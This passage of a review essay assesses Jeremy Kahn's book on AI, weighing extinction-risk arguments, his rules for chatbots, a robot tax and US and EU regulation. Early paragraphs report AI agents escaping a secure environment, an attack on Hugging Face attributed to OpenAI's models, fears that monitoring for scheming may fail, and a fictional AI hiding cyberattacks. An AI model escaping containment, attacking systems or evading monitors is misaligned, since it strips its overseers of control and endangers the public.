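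Kraus accepts that this could happen but not that it is almost certain. No one yet knows how hard alignment will be, and the comparison with evolution is imperfect because no engineer could pause evolution to test the results. An intelligent AI would also not necessarily be powerful, because better security could stop it from stealing a copy of itself, other AI systems could watch it for signs of scheming, and rival AIs might oppose it. Kraus also doubts that AI will suddenly go from being safe to study to being unstoppable. If it improves gradually, people will see warning signs and can use each generation to help make the next one safe.

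Events in 2026 have helped both sides. Kraus suggested that superintelligence might be less worrying than nuclear weapons because its forerunners were mostly harmless chat assistants, but the attack on Hugging Face weakened that point. His hope of monitoring AI for signs of scheming also looks less secure. In September 2026, Kahn reported in Fortune that safety experts feared the design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor.

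On the other hand, the world has been more alert to the dangers of AI than it is in the story Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate their case. In the story, an AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Its developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. By the time Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in November 2026, with the proof that Häggström discusses, OpenAI had publicly attributed the attack on Hugging Face to its own models. In *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026), Kahn reported that both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown.

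But noticing a problem is easier than solving it. In late September, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said its agents had again escaped a secure environment, and the company paused training for the second time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a good case that current methods are unreliable, but not that failure is nearly certain.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. These estimates, like Kahn's "remote", are personal judgements, because there are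 no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

Even if Kahn is right about the odds, his call for "some effort" to prevent human extinction is too weak. A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive is equivalent, on average, to 83 million deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

Kahn now treats loss of control as an urgent problem, whereas in 2024 he warned against giving it too much attention. In April 2025 he wrote in Fortune that the industry expected AGI sooner but was giving safety "increasingly short shrift". In July 2026 he and Forlini called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and in September he argued that it should be "ringing alarm bells". By November he described "an unnerving sense of vertigo" about the race to build AI. These statements don't imply that he thinks extinction is likely.

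### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In his 2024 newsletter, Kahn wrote that work on extinction should not "distract or crowd out" work on AI's more immediate problems. Albergotti (2026) shares this worry in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* and argues that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as the disruption of work and society.

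Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout.

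This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once. But the experiments measured public concern, while Kahn was writing about effort. A foundation that funds research on extinction can't spend the same money on studying bias in lending, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. To find out whether one kind of work displaces the other, researchers would have to follow budgets and laws over several years.

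Recent politics offers rough evidence against Kahn's worry. The podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) introduced extinction as a subject people had dropped. According to Kahn, when politicians discussed AI regulation at all in this period, they talked about issues like jobs, data centres, discrimination and mental health. Yet regulation had mostly stalled, so fear of extinction can hardly have been the main obstacle. Kahn did not find the air "electric with possibility" until September, after warnings from AI companies' own staff had dominated the news for a week.

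## What rules does Kahn propose, and would they work?

Kahn wants people to keep control of serious decisions, outsiders to inspect AI companies, and profitable firms to pay a tax if they replace workers with machines. His strongest proposals are to make vendors prove that medical AI helps patients, and to ban companies from paying to influence a chatbot's answers. The robot tax would be fairly easy to administer, but it would miss firms that simply stop hiring. AI companies and American states have since adopted some of his proposals, while Congress has struggled to agree on a law.

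### Keeping people in charge

Kahn's first rule is that people should keep the final say in policing, war, lending and welfare. But in policing, even the software's advice can be unfair, because police record more crime where they patrol more, and a program trained on their records may keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods. According to Publishers Weekly, Kahn wants developers to make up for past racism by "specifying equality as a goal alongside predictive accuracy". That goal doesn't specify what should be equal. Giving every neighbourhood the same number of patrols may not give innocent people in each the same chance of being stopped, and somebody answerable to the public should decide which of the two to make equal.

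Putting a person in charge achieves little if they approve whatever the software recommends. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Debunking AI myths*, Kahn described the work of Jessica Marquez, who studies at NASA how people work with automated systems. People are bad at jobs that consist only of watching a machine, because they can't stay alert for long. Kahn therefore wants people to be AI's "teammates" rather than its inspectors. He suggests that a person write the first draft and the AI criticise it, and that firms run drills with a deliberate mistake in the software's output. Salespeople might also write a pitch without AI once a quarter to keep up the skill.

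These suggestions matter more than the rule. A law can require a loan officer to sign every refusal, but an officer with two minutes for each file will probably sign what the software proposes. A regulator could check for this by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers reject.

Kahn also wants developers to measure how well people perform with AI, and to stop constantly pitting AI against people. The main obstacle is time. A developer can test a model on thousands of exam questions overnight, but a trial with working accountants takes weeks, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new model. Such trials make more sense for software that does one high-stakes job than for a general chatbot.

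Kahn wants vendors of medical software to show that patients do better when it is used. He told Alation that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such software in the United States, often accepts tests on historical data instead. A program may find tumours accurately in old scans but still not help patients if doctors ignore its warnings. It may even harm patients if it leads doctors to treat tumours that would never have caused trouble.

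Sangani, his host, asked who would define a good outcome, since an insurer may care more about its costs than about the patient's health in ten years. Kahn would leave much of that decision to professional bodies. His standard is demanding but realistic. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Cancers appeared between screenings no more often in the AI group, and its radiologists had far fewer scans to read. But a trial like this takes years, so regulators would have to decide which software updates need a new one.

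### Rules for chatbots

To combat hidden bias, Kahn wants governments to make companies reveal far more about how they train their models and allow independent audits. The audits are more important, and they need to test the product people use. In the Cornell experiment on latent persuasion, the researchers slanted a finished model by giving it instructions, so no description of its training would have exposed the slant.

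He also wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to ban deals in which a company pays for a chatbot to recommend its products, send traffic to its website or endorse its views. If you ask an assistant to buy you running shoes, it should pick the pair that suits you, not the brand that pays most. Kahn told Masters of Scale that news organisations that licensed their articles to chatbot companies were already negotiating for more prominent display as well, and that he expected big consumer brands to follow.

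Kahn would encourage subscriptions instead, because a company funded by subscriptions has less reason to serve advertisers. In the Alation interview he accepted a weaker rule, under which companies could let advertising shape answers if they fully disclosed it. The ban is better because disclosure helps someone who reads the answer, but not someone who has told an AI agent to buy shoes and never sees why it chose them.

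Kahn thinks people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system, and he wants rules against overuse by children. California adopted a version of both in October 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, and to remind children every three hours to take a break.

Kahn's most doubtful idea is that regulators could require chatbots to challenge misinformed beliefs and present other viewpoints. He points to Project Debater, an IBM system that could find evidence for both sides of an argument. One Goodreads reader objected that his calls for regulation ignore free speech, and in the United States that objection has serious legal force. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In July 2024, eight days before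 the book came out, the Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a government may not force social media platforms to change their mix of posts just to achieve a better balance of views. The law on chatbots is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The idea has problems even where the constitution allows it. A chatbot that had to present other viewpoints on vaccines might have to repeat the claims that Kahn wants it to challenge, unless an official decided which beliefs were misinformed. Officials might abuse that power. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. A government that could decide how every chatbot balanced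 viewpoints would have more influence over opinion than any advertiser. It would be safer to let companies choose how their chatbots handle disagreement, and have auditors publish the results.

### The robot tax

Kahn's robot tax is meant to make firms treat AI as a copilot. Sangani called it a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on the harm a business does to others. Kahn told Alation that a firm would pay if it deployed AI and made mass layoffs while its profits were growing, but that a failing business that cut jobs to survive would pay nothing.

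The four firms below are invented. All of them deploy AI.

| Invented firm | Profits | What happens to jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Insurance | Growing | It lays off 800 claims handlers after AI takes over their work | Pays the tax |
| Birch Travel | None; it is losing money | It lays off 800 booking agents after AI takes over their work | Exempt |
| Cedar Bank | Growing | It leaves 800 posts unfilled as staff quit, and AI does the work | Escapes the tax |
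| Dogwood Foods | Growing | It lays off 800 factory workers because a product has stopped selling | Pays the tax |

The tax treats Alder and Birch as Kahn intends. Cedar eliminates as many jobs as Alder but pays nothing, because it fires nobody. This is a large gap, since the American payroll evidence suggests that AI has hurt young workers mainly through jobs they did not get. The tax might even reduce hiring further, because a firm may later be taxed for laying off the people it hires now. A start-up that uses AI from the beginning and never hires staff would also avoid the tax.

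Sangani warned of this kind of side effect. After the US began requiring labels on food containing sesame, some manufacturers added sesame to their products to avoid having to clean their production lines. This complied with the law but left people with allergies fewer foods to choose from.

Dogwood has to pay for layoffs that AI did not cause. Kahn accepts mistakes like this to keep the rule simple. Some economists had suggested formulas that compare the competitive advantages of an automated system and of people, but he thought a tax agency would struggle to apply them. His own version presumes that automation is to blame when a growing firm makes a big effort to automate and sheds many workers. He called it "slightly cruder" but easier to use.

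Kahn is right that proof would be hard to get. Since March 2025 New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, but an employer who doesn't want to say yes can blame a reorganisation. But his rule becomes cruder as AI spreads. Once nearly every large firm uses AI, the robot tax becomes a tax on layoffs at profitable firms, and a firm that uses AI as a copilot would still owe it if it had to cut jobs for some other reason.

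Kahn has also described the test for growth in different ways. He told Alation that profits must be growing, but he refers to growing sales in *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI’s Impact on Our Future* and asks for both in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). If Alder's sales were flat and its profits rose only because it had cut its wage bill, it would pay under the profits test but not under the other two, even though this is the clearest case of replacing people to save money.

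The effect of the tax also depends on its rate. If each of Alder's 800 posts costs $60,000 a year, eliminating them saves $48 million a year, less the cost of the AI. A single payment of $10 million would not stop Alder from eliminating them, whereas a tax of $48 million a year would, but it would also prevent some of the productivity growth Kahn hopes for. Bill Gates suggested a simpler scale, in which a robot that takes over $50,000 worth of a factory worker's labour would be taxed at a similar level to the worker's income tax (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). This scale works better for a machine that replaces one worker than for software that does a tenth of the work of thousands of people.

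A better robot tax would follow a firm's total workforce, including contractors, over several years. Cedar and Alder would then both pay, though Dogwood would still be taxed wrongly. Legislators would first need to know how common each case is. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would help by making large employers report the layoffs they attribute to AI and the jobs they leave unfilled because of it.

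### Europe, California and a federal law

Kahn told Alation that the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, rests on sensible principles but might be too burdensome for small businesses. He liked that it deals mainly with how companies use AI and is stricter where the risk is higher. It regulates a model only when the model is so general that rules on its uses would not be enough. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the company that develops or sells them, although Kahn said the Act puts the onus on the company that deploys a system.

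Kahn thought the EU's AI Act might become a global standard, as Europe's privacy law had. But some AI companies were already holding back features from Europe, so he also thought the market might split. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The Act's disclosure rules are closer to what Kahn asks for in the book. Since August 2025 they have required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained them on.

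California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes, including incidents causing at least $500 million in damage, and exempted smaller models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Kahn thought the bill was "a step in the right direction", but he took two criticisms seriously. One was that developers who publish their models for anyone to use can't control what people do with them. The other was that a business that fine-tunes a model, by training it further for its own purposes, might be liable for a fault in the original.

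The final bill had dealt with part of this, since a business that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not have counted as the developer. Kahn also mentioned criminal liability for individuals, but legislators had already removed the bill's criminal penalties for perjury.

The only thing Kahn found really unreasonable was that California was acting alone. He doesn't want each of the 50 states to have its own AI act. He wants Congress to set general principles and leave the details to an agency, which could take expert advice and revise its rules without a new law. In *5 Dramatic Predictions*, he also calls for an international agency to help countries deploy AI safely and "call out those that don't".

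Revisable rules suit a technology that changes faster than Congress can legislate. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress would therefore have to state precisely which decisions it was handing over, or companies could challenge the agency's rules in court. A new president can also loosen rules that are easy to revise. Kahn expected that Trump, if he won the 2024 election, would cancel President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

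### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly called it a "helpful roadmap" and one of the more convincing accounts of how AI will change society. getAbstract, a company that summarises books, rated it 9 out of 10. The business blogger Bob Morris called it a "brilliant, substantial contribution to the business world". His review mostly lists passages he valued and doesn't examine Kahn's proposals. Readers on Goodreads repeatedly complained that Kahn makes the same points too often and that the last part is too dark.

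Kirkus Reviews found Kahn a reliable guide but thought the key weakness was how anyone would devise and carry out his "Goldilocks" solutions, which are neither too strict nor too lax. It said that political institutions had dealt poorly with technology so far, and that the idea of society agreeing on limits seemed "more hopeful than realistic".

### Has anyone carried out his proposals?

Chatbot advertising has arrived in a milder form than Kahn feared. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT writes. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep its Claude chatbot free of ads.

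OpenAI's promise is consistent with the rule Kahn wanted the FTC to impose, but the company set that limit itself and could change it. In 2024 Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort". American law already forbids deceptive advertising, which probably covers a paid recommendation that a chatbot presents as neutral. It is less likely to cover a clearly labelled one, so Kahn's ban would still go further than existing law. Enforcing the ban would require access to OpenAI's contracts and systems, because an outsider who sees ChatGPT recommend a brand can't tell whether the brand paid for it.

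Outside inspection has come further than Kirkus might have expected. In January 2026 Kahn reported in Fortune that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that calls for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

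Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The assessors may have similar access, but they have less power. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. AI companies can choose their assessors and decline to renew the arrangement, and a less careful competitor doesn't have to have any. METR is best known for measuring whether models could become dangerous, but Kahn wanted auditors to look for hidden slants that might sway millions of users, and little of that work has been done.

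Kahn's account of the industry explains why voluntary steps are not enough. He told Alation that Altman had asked Congress for regulation while OpenAI lobbied against it. Kahn thought this was less hypocritical than it looked, because the heads of the leading laboratories feel bound to keep up with their rivals and would like a government to impose rules on all of them at once.

The states have done most of the legislating so far. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Six months later, Fortune (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing them anyway, to regulate chatbots used by children, govern employers' use of AI and prevent catastrophes. Legislators had abandoned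 some earlier, broader attempts.

So far the states have not created the chaos of 50 AI acts that Kahn feared. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that no single state was about to set policy for the whole country. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law with extensive duties for developers, and the state's leaders were considering changes before it took effect. Carnegie saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development, which is a national industry that affects national security. This suggests a better division than Kahn's, in which Congress could regulate how companies build the most powerful models while states continued to regulate uses such as hiring and insurance, where they already have laws and officials.

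A House draft of June 2026 came close to that division. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, which is close to what Kahn wanted.

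Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's part in it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more willing to regulate but no quick way to pass a law.

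Kirkus was therefore right about Congress but too pessimistic about politics in general, since California passed a compromise a year after its first attempt failed. One obstacle in Congress is the single national standard that Kahn wants, because states would have to give up laws they can enforce today in exchange for federal rules that a new agency might take years to write. Congress could make that easier to accept by leaving each state law in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
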